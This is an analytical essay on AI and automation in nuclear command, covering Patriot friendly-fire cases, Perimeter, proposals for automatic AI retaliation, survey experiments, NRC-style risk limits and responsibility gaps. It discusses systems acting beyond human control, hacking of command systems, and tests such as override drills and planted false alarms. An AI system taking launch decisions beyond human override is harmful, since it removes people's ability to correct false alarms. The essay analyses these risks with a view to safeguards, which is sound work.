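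A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Accounts of the Navy loss differ on whether a person approved the shot.

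The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, examined these incidents and concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also blamed poor friend-or-foe identification equipment and the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, from Fox News, reported that the panel still called the system a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Friendly aircraft accounted for two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, a share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called "unacceptable".

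The crews had authority and, at least in semi-automatic mode, a working control, but they had little time and little information beyond the classification they were supposed to check. Holding fire was also dangerous. According to teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while mistakenly shooting at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Using round figures of 1,000 and 10 deaths, and assuming the shot would hit, a crew trying to minimise deaths should fire whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds about 1% (10 ÷ 1,010). With stakes like these, a crew could exercise good judgement and still almost never veto a shot.

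The Army first responded by telling units to operate manually and to avoid letting batteries fight on their own, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In the same briefing, the Army acknowledged that exercises had already shown that the system positively identified too few aircraft. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board said the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never led to a robust fix. Manual operation gives a crew more control over firing but does not help them identify the target. Another Army measure, marking out safe areas for friendly aircraft in advance, did not depend on a last-minute veto.

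### Restraint and launch

People can override a system towards restraint or towards launch. Petrov chose restraint when he treated his warning system's alarm as false. An officer could override towards launch by deciding that the sensors had missed a real attack, or by bypassing a lock that was blocking a weapon.

Wrongly holding fire leaves a leader more options than wrongly firing. The leader may lose the silo missiles but can still order submarines to retaliate an hour later, whereas a launch cannot be undone. The trade-off is different for Patriot, because a Patriot shot can destroy the incoming missile, while nuclear retaliation cannot stop warheads already on their way.

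This is a good reason for rules to protect overrides towards restraint more strongly. Existing safeguards already favour restraint. Under the two-person rule, one person can stop the pair from acting by refusing, but cannot launch alone. There are three objections to going further and protecting only overrides towards restraint.

Letting any officer block a launch could weaken deterrence, because an enemy may hope that one will. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the United States has a high degree of confidence that its people would carry out a president's order, and a broad right to refuse would reduce that confidence. The right could be limited to doubts about whether a warning is true or an order is genuine, and exclude disagreement with the president's policy.

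Sensors can also miss an attack. If cities are burning but the warning system shows nothing, someone must be able to act on the visible destruction. Only the leader needs this power, exercised through the usual order and codes. It need not extend to warning officers or software engineers.

The objection I find hardest to answer in practice concerns who decides.

 

An officer who holds back a warning, as Petrov did, takes a decision away from superiors who may know things the officer doesn't. A rule can reduce this problem by requiring officers to pass the warning on with their doubts attached and barring anyone further up from removing those doubts. The rule would also have to protect officers from punishment for honest mistakes, or few would record their doubts.

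### A leader who ignores correct advice

Suppose a warning model correctly indicates that no missiles are coming, but a frightened president doesn't believe it and orders a launch. Officers would have to transmit the order, and it would comply with every pledge the nuclear states have made about human control, since a human made the decision.

Vaddi argues that using nuclear weapons is inherently a political decision, which draws on a president's experience and judgement of how other people will react. If analysis alone were enough, he says, governments could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago. His argument is strong on what to do once the facts are known, but weaker on whether missiles are in the air, a factual question on which a good model might be right more often than a president woken at night.

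One remedy would be a machine veto, such as a lock that blocked any launch under attack until two kinds of sensor had confirmed the attack. The American pledges would probably allow this, because a person would still have to authorise the launch, but Britain's promise of political control "at all times" would not. However, a fault or a hacker could then disarm the country, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to try to cause such a failure. A milder rule would require a second senior official to agree to a launch whenever warning staff report no confirmed attack. This would keep the decision with people and add delay only when the evidence was against an attack.

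### Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

Some strategists think the greater danger is that no human will be alive to give the order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, for that situation. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once somebody had activated the system, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a communications link to the leadership, and if there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

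On this account a person still made the final choice, but other accounts leave that person out. The War on the Rocks article says that losing contact with the leadership leads to the launch of special missiles that transmit authorisation codes to the nuclear forces, which then fire. Outsiders cannot determine which version is right, or whether Russia has since changed the design. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved.

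Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less likely to fire on an unconfirmed warning, because they could expect retaliation even if they were killed. That benefit depends on the system waiting for actual explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a satellite signal.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed an AI-based system for the United States that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and direct the forces. Their reason was that warning times are shrinking. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning. Deterrence requires an enemy to believe that America will detect an attack, decide and respond, and that belief might fail if an attack could outrun the process. They acknowledged that their proposal went well beyond Perimeter,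 because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

They also listed three alternatives: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and missiles placed close enough to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure. They did not insist on automation over these. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) nevertheless summed up the proposal as giving AI control of the launch button.

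Their later War on the Rocks article proposes a system that fits that description. In peacetime, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the earlier choice that most closely fits it. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and the system would bring in a person if they disagreed.

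The peacetime rehearsal is a good idea with or without automation because, as the article notes, presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises. Agreement between the algorithms is less reassuring, because false data such as the simulated attack of 1979 could cause the same error in all of them. The president's choices would also be only as good as the list of scenarios, and the system would match an unforeseen attack to the closest entry.

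*Whither Skynet* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the premise that warning time is collapsing. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but O'Brien says it is slower over a long flight, which gives leaders more time. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He also doubts that software would cope with a real crisis, in which an adversary would feed sensors misleading data and then start destroying them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned software that plays the board game Go, but O'Brien points out that a Go program always has the position of every piece.

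### An experiment on automated threats

Automation could also serve an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), distinguish Perimeter's defensive purpose from using an automated launch system to coerce other states. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way.

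They tested this in three survey experiments in Britain, published in January 2026. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version people kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russian warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on.

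Participants estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said how much they supported crossing it. The table shows the effect of an automated threat compared with one under human control.

| Sample | Estimated chance of nuclear use | Willingness to cross the line | Estimated chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Over 13 percentage points higher |
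| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% either way) | Support about 9 percentage points lower | No significant difference |

The result for members of parliament matters most because they are closest to the people who would decide. The difference of nine percentage points amounts to about ten people out of 117. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in fifty. Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 draft, *Out of the Loop*, reports a shift of only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

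The members' answers also do not fit the theory neatly. Automation was supposed to make them back down by making the threat more believable, yet they thought nuclear use was about equally likely in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse to the public. The design may also have drawn attention to the difference, since each member read both versions, while each member of the public read only one.

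Even in the first public sample, 42% to 47% supported crossing the line. The experiments show that automation might give an aggressor some extra leverage in one imagined crisis. They did not test whether it would deter a surprise attack, which is Lowther and McGiffin's purpose for it. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any state adopt it.

### False alarms, hacking and bluffing

An automatic launch system turns a false alarm directly into a nuclear strike. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a sensor raises one false alarm in 100,000 hours. A system that fired on that sensor alone would have about a one-in-300 chance of launching by mistake during a two-week crisis, and about an 8% chance if left on for a year. An independent second sensor would cut both risks sharply. A coercer may welcome some fear of accidents because it gives the target another reason to back down,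 but the coercer would also suffer the consequences of an accident.

Hacking could let an outsider start a nuclear war or stop a country from retaliating. The 2025 draft cites war games in which 11% to 21% of the groups able to hack an opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack in one scenario. It also notes that Stuxnet damaged an Iranian nuclear plant whose computers were not connected to the internet. Vaddi thinks outside experts may have focused a little too much on such weaknesses, because the use of AI in nuclear decision support is still limited. That argument would not apply to an AI system with the power to launch nuclear weapons.

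The possibility of bluffing weakens the coercive argument in particular, because a government can claim to have switched on a machine it never built, or build one with a hidden off switch. The experiments removed most of this doubt by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even an uncertain claim could frighten an opponent, and that a demonstration could make it more convincing. But the threat gets its force from leaders having no override they could be talked into using, and without an override they cannot correct a false alarm.

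### Submarines and people instead of machines

Retaliation after a leader's death has to be certain, but not fast. Submarines at sea can wait for days, and O'Brien suggests giving their commanders sealed instructions, as Britain does. He also proposes mobile command posts, backup communications, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so that the president can stay somewhere relatively safe for more hours. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on surviving forces means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But automatic retaliation would save most of those people only by deterring the attack.

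McGuire is "profoundly worried" that better sensors and AI will expose submarines, and would not bet on their safety even over the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think this will happen soon. If McGuire is right, the United States would need other forces that could survive an attack, such as mobile missiles. A computer that fires quickly would be a poor substitute, because it would have to act on a warning before anyone could confirm it.

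Leaders can also delegate to people. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders authority to launch in various circumstances, according to the 2025 draft, and officers had such authority under Perimeter if the bunker account is correct. Delegation creates a risk that an officer will launch without good reason. But an officer in a bunker can wait, try another telephone line, or ask whether the explosion was an accident.

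For the United States, Britain and France, submarines and delegation together seem to meet the defensive need. The case is harder for a state with few weapons, no secure submarines and a leader who distrusts the officers. McGuire attributes Russia's interest in automation to that kind of distrust, and North Korea's law suggests similar distrust. Such a state could still keep most of the deterrent benefit if it delegated authority only after confirmed nuclear explosions on its territory, and only to several officers who had to agree. Submarines and delegation would not give an aggressor the full coercive effect of a machine that nobody can stop, but the requirement for human control is meant to prevent that effect.

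## Making human control testable

None of the national pledges on human control includes a test. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards". Such agreements could set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch or list conditions that a system must meet.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear-armed states to agree first that AI in nuclear command should not raise the risk of nuclear use. States would then turn that goal into a measurable limit, such as a chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Each state could choose how to meet the limit, with or without AI. Saltini and Pan object that a rule such as "keep a human in the loop" gives no assurance about how likely an accident is, and that new kinds of AI failure will appear faster than negotiators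 can write rules against them.

### The civil nuclear model

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, at first chose a set of accidents to guard against and required particular safety features, without working out how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 systematically quantified those risks with tools such as the event tree, a diagram that starts from one fault and branches at each safeguard, with probabilities for the safeguard working and failing.

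The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? In risk-informed regulation, the NRC weighs the answers together with engineering judgement, safety margins and defence in depth (layering safeguards so that safety never depends on only one). It rejects "risk-based" regulation, in which decisions would rest on the numbers alone, because a risk assessment may leave out something important.

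Performance-based regulation requires a result that inspectors can measure or calculate and lets the operator choose the method. The NRC gives the example of a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by rip-cord or automatic device. At a reactor, an inspector would care more about whether a pump works than whether the maintenance technician took a course.

The NRC's own numbers have had a smaller role than Saltini and Pan suggest. They cite a 1986 benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, which they say the regulator later refined. According to the NRC's *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1998), the 1986 policy only proposed that figure for further study. The staff could not develop it without making it much stricter than the agency's health goals, and the commissioners ended the work in 1993.

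The benchmark that lasted was a chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. In 1997 the NRC's chairman noted that several operating plants did not meet it, according to their own assessments. Another NRC paper records that the safety goals were for general use and "not to make specific licensing decisions", so the regulator used the benchmark to help judge its rules rather than to decide which plants could run.

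The approach is still spreading. A new reactor licensing route built on both ideas took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It is less prescriptive than the older routes but optional, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee thought sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures would make it hard to show with great confidence that a reactor's fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years. It therefore proposed a separate limit on how often a melt leads to a large release, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Nothing contains a missile launched by mistake, so safety in nuclear command depends entirely on prevention. Saltini and Pan's example is also a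 thousand times stricter than once in 10,000 years.

The other difference is what happens when a safeguard fails. The NRC white paper accepts a performance-based rule only if missing the target is not in itself an immediate safety concern. A limit on accidental launches fails that condition if it is judged by actual launches, since the first sign of a breach could be a nuclear war. Assessors would have to measure something earlier, such as how often officers accept a false alarm in a test.

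### One chain of failures

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree that begins with an AI system generating false threat data. Backup systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, operators may check the data against the original sensor readings. If that check also fails, staff recommend a strike based on the false data. An analyst would multiply the probabilities along this path, do the same for every other starting fault, and add up the results. If the total exceeded the limit, the state would have to remove the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen its safeguards.

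A shorter chain with invented figures shows how this works:

chance of accidental launch per year = serious false alarms per year × chance that the human accepts one × chance that later checks also fail

With 0.1 serious false alarms a year (one a decade) and a 1% chance of failure at each of the other two steps, the risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year. If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, but officers come to trust the system and accept 20% of the false alarms that remain, the risk doubles to 2 in 100,000 a year.

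| Arrangement | Serious false alarms a year | Human accepts | Later checks fail | Risk of accidental launch a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI, officers as sceptical as before | 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| AI, break-even | 0.01 | 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI, officers much more trusting | 0.01 | 20% | 1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| AI, trusting officers, later checks share the fault | 0.01 | 20% | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |

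If AI cuts the number of false alarms to a tenth, the acceptance rate can rise up to tenfold, in this example from 1% to 10%, before the risk exceeds its old level. A hundredfold cut could not raise the risk in this example, because the acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%, but that holds only if the later checks work as well as before.

An acceptance rate of 20% is plausible, because the civilian comparison group in the study of West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about aircraft almost that often.

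The last row shows how a common-mode failure affects the calculated risk. The 1% failure rate for later checks must apply to false alarms that have already convinced an officer, which are likely to be the most convincing ones. If the later staff look at the same AI output and repeat the officer's mistake half the time, the risk is 50 times higher than in the row above. An analyst who assumed that the checks were independent would miss this increase.

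Annual averages can hide a similar problem. Suppose that, without AI, a crisis takes up 1% of the year, or about four days, and that during it the officer and the later checks each fail half the time. Those four days would add a risk of 1 in 4,000, 25 times the risk from the rest of the year. The NRC's advisers raised the same point about reactors, which can be much more dangerous for short periods, such as during some maintenance work. They asked for guidance on cases like a core-damage rate of 1 in 100 a year lasting one day. A limit on accidental launches would also need a separate figure for crises.

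### Items an assessor could pass or fail

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), offers material for a checklist. It calls for standards on testing and verification, regular reviews and, as in the European Union's AI Act, stricter requirements for riskier systems.

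Herbert Lin of Stanford University sets out five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He holds that people remain the most important part of nuclear command, that the risk from AI depends on a country's forces and doctrine, and that states are unlikely to reach acceptable agreements on AI because nobody could verify them. He therefore looks to states to restrain their own use of AI, and to use it where it can strengthen human control. For the fourth principle, self-restraint, he lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

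- mistakes would have minor consequences
- companies are pursuing something similar, so there is experience to draw on
- people have enough time to review the output
- someone can check the output against a clear truth
- the rest of the system can work without the AI
- something independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

Software that predicts when parts will wear out can meet all six conditions. A model that combines satellite and radar data into one assessment does badly on the first and third, and only partly meets the fourth because there is no real attack to test it against. Lin says the conditions cannot be measured on a common scale, and that policymakers should ask how many a system meets. This conflicts with Saltini and Pan's hope of reducing everything to one probability.

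The table turns these ideas into seven items. Several of the tests are inferences that go further than their sources do.

| Item | What would count as a pass | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Functions closed to AI | A written list exists, and no AI takes part in the functions on it | Shanahan (authorising and executing a launch); Su and colleagues (autonomous nuclear weapons) |
| Independent warning channels | A fault planted in one sensor's data does not change what officers see from the other | Existing American practice of using two kinds of sensor; the planted fault is an inference |
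| Minimum time for deliberation | In exercises, the person deciding has the agreed number of minutes after receiving the AI's output | Lin (adequate time for review); a fixed minimum is an inference |
| Planted false alarms | Crews reject nearly all of them and still report simulated attacks | Inference from Saltini and Pan's event tree |
| Override drills | Crews switch the AI off without notice and keep working | Su and colleagues (a shutdown mechanism); Lin (separable AI); the drill is an inference |
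| Logs | An investigator can reconstruct what the AI showed and what each person did | Gillibrand's bill and the Senate committee's text |
| Re-certification | No updated model enters service until it has passed the earlier tests again | Su and colleagues (regular review); making every update a trigger is an inference |

The first item is hard to check when nuclear and conventional systems overlap. The Arms Control Association warns that the Pentagon plans to merge the two command systems, and that badly configured software meant for conventional forces could then cause an accidental nuclear launch. An assessor would therefore have to trace shared software as well as systems labeled nuclear. Similarly, Su and colleagues think their proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might have to cover every platform that can carry either kind of weapon, since a state could otherwise call its systems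 conventional.

A minimum time for deliberation may force a choice about strategy. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* predicts that AI-enabled warfare will shorten the time for human judgement and give commanders menus of options generated by an algorithm, so the minimum should be counted from when the person receives the output. If the rule required ten minutes after radar confirmation, the president could not decide by minute 17 of Blair's timetable, and the United States would have to give up launching its silo missiles under attack. A state that keeps its weapons on submarines could accept the same rule with little change to its strategy. Lin's second principle applies here, because the same warning model is far less dangerous in a country that does not need to act on it within minutes.

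Planted false alarms would measure how often crews accept a false alarm as real, which is the missing number in the risk chain. Airports already test screeners this way by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. If crews accepted none of 30 planted alarms, their true acceptance rate would probably be below about 10%, the break-even point in the example. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 planted alarms with none accepted. The tests would also have to include simulated attacks that look consistent on every sensor, because otherwise a crew that dismissed everything would pass. They would have to run on computers cut off from the live network, since the 1979 alarm began with a test on a live system.

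Some software updates need more scrutiny than others. For changes at reactors, the NRC's advisers supported three bands: risk increases small enough to accept, increases too large to accept, and increases in between that need more analysis. A military could sort model updates the same way, but only after running the tests, because a small change to a machine-learning model can have effects that nobody predicted.

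### Objections to the number

The most basic difficulty is that accidental launches are too rare for their rate to be measured directly. Confirming from experience alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000,000 a year would take about 30 million years without an accident. Roughly 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch anywhere support only the claim that the worldwide rate is below about 4% a year.

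The NRC has a similar problem with core damage, and estimates its likelihood from the failure rates of individual parts. That works well for pumps, which run every day in many plants. In the warning chain, records can provide the frequency of false alarms, and tests can provide the rate at which officers accept them. The estimate of how a president would respond to a false alarm is the weakest. Nobody has data on this, because no false alarm has ever led American officers to convene the conference that includes the president.

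Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human and organisational failings poorly. They also concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They argue that the effort would still be worthwhile because it would expose pledges of human control as inadequate. This does not quite follow, because if nobody can calculate the risk, nobody knows whether a system with a human in the loop is safe or unsafe. But a government that could not calculate the risk would also have no basis for claiming that AI had made its system safer.

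The general goal, that AI should not raise the risk, is the more useful half of the proposal because it needs much less evidence than the numerical goal. If the later checks stay the same, an assessor only has to find out whether the acceptance rate has risen by a larger factor than false alarms have fallen, and does not need to know how a president would behave.

Adversaries make a model's past error rate a weak predictor of its future one. An enemy who wants to cause a false alarm or hide a real attack will study the system to find inputs that fool the model. A state can hire experts to attack its own system and measure how often they succeed, but the result applies only to those experts and the methods they tried.

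Secrecy makes the calculation easy to manipulate. The NRC is separate from the companies it licenses, but a military office that assessed its own command system would know which answer its superiors wanted. It could produce that answer by treating two connected safeguards as independent, an assumption that changes the result fiftyfold in the example above. Su and colleagues suggest that fail-safe reviews, such as the one the United States held in 2022, should examine technical failures of AI models. Reviewers with security clearance could challenge the assumptions, but a foreign government would still have to trust the result. Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to lead research into the methods, which the two countries could compare without revealing their own figures.

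The most serious moral objection is that a numerical risk limit may allow what states ought to forbid. Saltini and Pan's limit applies regardless of the technology used, so a machine that launched missiles by itself would meet it if its calculated risk were low enough. The NRC's advisers regard it as a benefit that a reactor operator can offset a small increase in one risk with a reduction elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a state could also let AI authenticate launch orders because a better radar had reduced the risk of false warnings.

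Non-nuclear states may refuse to endorse any figure. Su and colleagues report that some of these states' officials already fear that talk of human control legitimises a human decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreeing on a rate of accidental launch could seem worse. Small annual risks do accumulate across states and years. If each of the nine nuclear states had a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a century would be about 1 in 110. At Saltini and Pan's limit, it would be about 1 in 11,000.

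### A threshold, a moratorium or a ban

A ban on AI in specified functions avoids most of these calculations, because the assessor only has to establish whether those functions use AI. It suits the authorisation and execution of a launch, where AI offers little benefit and nobody can undo a mistake. Su and colleagues believe that no autonomous nuclear weapon is operational yet, so states would give up little by banning such weapons now. However, Su and colleagues think blanket prohibitions on capabilities are unlikely, because states see an advantage in having those capabilities.

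A wider ban would also give up some safety benefits. It would rule out the case in the second row of the risk table, where AI reduces the danger tenfold because officers stay sceptical. It would stop some uses that strengthen human control, too. Lin suggests that AI could flag worrying information about people with access to nuclear weapons for a human to review, and could help confirm those people's identities from patterns such as the way they walk.

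For models that merge warning data, a moratorium seems better than a permanent ban or a calculated limit. The models might be beneficial, but no tests that would show this are on the public record. During the moratorium, a state could run the model beside the existing system, without showing its output to duty officers, and count the false alarms from each. It could also measure how often officers accepted planted alarms in a simulator. The moratorium would end if the acceptance rate stayed below the break-even point and the later checks still had their own data. The state would need to set these conditions at the start. Otherwise it might lift the moratorium as soon as it suspected that a rival had moved ahead, or keep it forever because nobody had designed the tests.

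The probability limit would then be an extra condition, never sufficient by itself, much as the NRC uses its own numbers alongside defence in depth. It has an advantage over both a ban and a moratorium because it also covers equipment without AI. A 46-cent circuit apparently caused the false alarm of June 1980, and a limit on total risk would give a state a reason to look for such faults.

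## Responsibility of operators, commanders and leaders

A warning system could pass every such test and still contribute to a mistaken launch. People would then ask who was responsible, which could mean any of four things.

| Kind of responsibility | Who decides | What it requires | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Anyone, including the person concerned | Enough control over the act, and knowledge of the relevant facts or a culpable failure to learn them | Reproach, remorse, a duty to make amends |
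| Criminal guilt | A court | Proof of every element of an offence, usually including a state of mind | Prison or another sentence |
| Military discipline | A commander, a board or a court martial | Breach of a duty, order or standard, often through carelessness alone | Reprimand, loss of rank, dismissal |
| Political accountability | Legislators, party colleagues or voters | Holding the relevant office, with or without personal fault | Hostile questions, resignation, impeachment, defeat |

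Verdicts on responsibility often differ. Lord Carrington resigned as Britain's foreign secretary when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, but an official inquiry later attached no blame to the government for the invasion. Armed forces can also discipline commanders, without a criminal trial, for failing to control other people. After three civilians died under army interrogation in Kashmir in 2023, an Indian brigadier received a formal mark of "severe displeasure". The Tribune's *AFT upholds 'severe displeasure' against Brigadier in Poonch civilian deaths case* reports that the charges against him included failing to exercise proper command.

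### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems due although no person meets the conditions for being blamed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines create such gaps, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their shared reasoning runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee what would happen.
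2. Nobody has both control and foresight over a particular output of a learning system.
3. Some of the harm that such outputs cause calls for blame.
4. Therefore some harm calls for blame that nobody deserves.

Matthias argues that when a manual tells the operator how an ordinary machine will behave, the operator accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If a properly used candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine upsets this division because its behaviour depends partly on data that its makers never saw.

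Matthias gives the example of a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by what it has learned. The rover drives into a hole because of experience it gathered on Mars, although the operator gave no command and the programmer's algorithm was sound. Matthias adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. A warning officer who sees only a model's conclusion cannot supervise the model either.

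Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths and no one could answer for a war crime committed by such a weapon. The programmers may have warned buyers that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, the commander's orders do not determine which target it chooses, and punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Matthias thinks that people will not give up learning machines and that morality and law therefore have to adapt to them.

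### Objections to the premises

People often deserve blame for harm they could not foresee in detail. A drunk driver cannot predict which pedestrian they will hit, and may have little control by the time of the crash, but they had control when they decided to drive. By the same reasoning, whoever fields an unpredictable system is responsible for the risk. Matthias partly agrees, saying that the maker of a lift that learns might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. But he treats that as a separate matter, and says that statistics about a machine's performance are no guarantee against errors. Responsibility does not require such a guarantee, because an official who knows a model's error rate and adopts the model anyway has chosen to take that risk.

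During India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, an Indian munition built to circle and search for radars found none before its flight time ran out. It hit the Kirana Hills, near a site linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Free Press Journal's *Indian Drone Accidentally Hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills During Operation Sindoor* reports that India's former defence chief described the hit as accidental. The planners presumably knew how long the munition could fly, so they could have foreseen that it might come down somewhere in the area, though perhaps nobody could have predicted which hill it would hit.

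People can be responsible for a risk without being responsible for the deaths that follow. Suppose officials adopt a warning model after years of tests showing that it raises a tenth as many false alarms as the old software, and one of the remaining false alarms leads to a launch. Unlike a drunk driver, they made a good decision. Blaming them for the war would be like blaming a doctor for the rare fatal side effect of a vaccine worth giving. This case still leaves a responsibility gap, since no one is to blame for the deaths, but only because everyone took proper care.

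The premise about control is most plausible for machines that keep learning while in use. A state can freeze a warning model's parameters before deployment, so that engineers at least know which version they tested. The model would remain opaque, but its makers would not be in the rover programmer's position. Matthias also assumes that doing without learning machines is unrealistic. That may be true of lifts in a 90-storey tower, but the United States ran missile warning for decades without machine learning. Officials who can refuse a technology have a form of control that his examples omit.

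Control may also be spread across many people. Before the false alarm of 1979, someone decided not to pay for NORAD's separate test computer, and someone else ran a simulation on the live system. Each may deserve a little blame, but if a nuclear war had followed, the total could have seemed far too small. This problem predates AI and arises in any large organisation.

The remaining premise, that the harm calls for blame, can also be doubted. Earthquake victims need help and an explanation, but they don't need someone to blame. A mistaken nuclear strike is different because people built the weapons and kept them ready to fire within minutes. But this suggests blaming those people, which undermines the claim that there is no suitable person to blame. Sparrow's conclusion is also stricter than ordinary thinking about war. Soldiers sometimes kill because they reasonably believe false information,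 and few people think that one blameless mistake makes a whole war unjust.

### When a machine supplies the false belief

Matthias and Sparrow mostly discuss machines that act. In nuclear command, a person gives the launch order. If a leader launches because a machine's report has made them believe something false, they still have control over the act and lack only knowledge.

A false belief excuses a leader only if the leader had good reason to hold it. In the earlier hypothetical example, a single unconfirmed alarm in peacetime had about a 1% chance of being genuine. A president who knew this and fired anyway would clearly be to blame. In a crisis, the chance was about 91%, so a president who knew that figure and fired would be accepting about a one-in-eleven chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. People would argue about whether that choice was defensible, but the president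 would be responsible for it, so there would be no responsibility gap.

*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on AI advice about tactical nuclear weapons, describes a similar case. A model estimates a 70% probability of a second enemy strike, and leaders act on it and ignore the 30% chance of de-escalation. If the estimate is reliable, the leaders knew the risk and are responsible for taking it. But the estimate may be unreliable. In the article's opening scenario, an AI adviser recommends a nuclear demonstration with "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness". No country has enough experience of nuclear demonstrations to support such a number, so a leader who relied on it without asking where it came from would be at fault, along with whoever allowed the system to display it.

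The article recommends transparent models, partly because they make it easier to establish afterwards what happened. This would help with accountability, meaning a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences. There might still be no one to blame, because a full record could show that everyone behaved reasonably.

A responsibility gap is more likely when people wrongly think they have independent evidence. For example, staff might tell the president that satellites and radar both show an attack, when a common-mode failure in the model that merges their data produced both reports. The president would have good reason to believe the warning, and the duty officer would be unable to see the original data. If someone had rejected separate displays to save money, that person would be an obvious candidate for blame, since the danger of merging the data is well known. If a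 hacker had planted the signal, the hacker would be to blame.

A system can still have a fault that nobody had reason to suspect, even if its designers tested it properly and gave it separate data channels. Better precautions should make disasters less frequent, but they also make it more likely that nobody is to blame for those that do happen.

### The moral crumple zone

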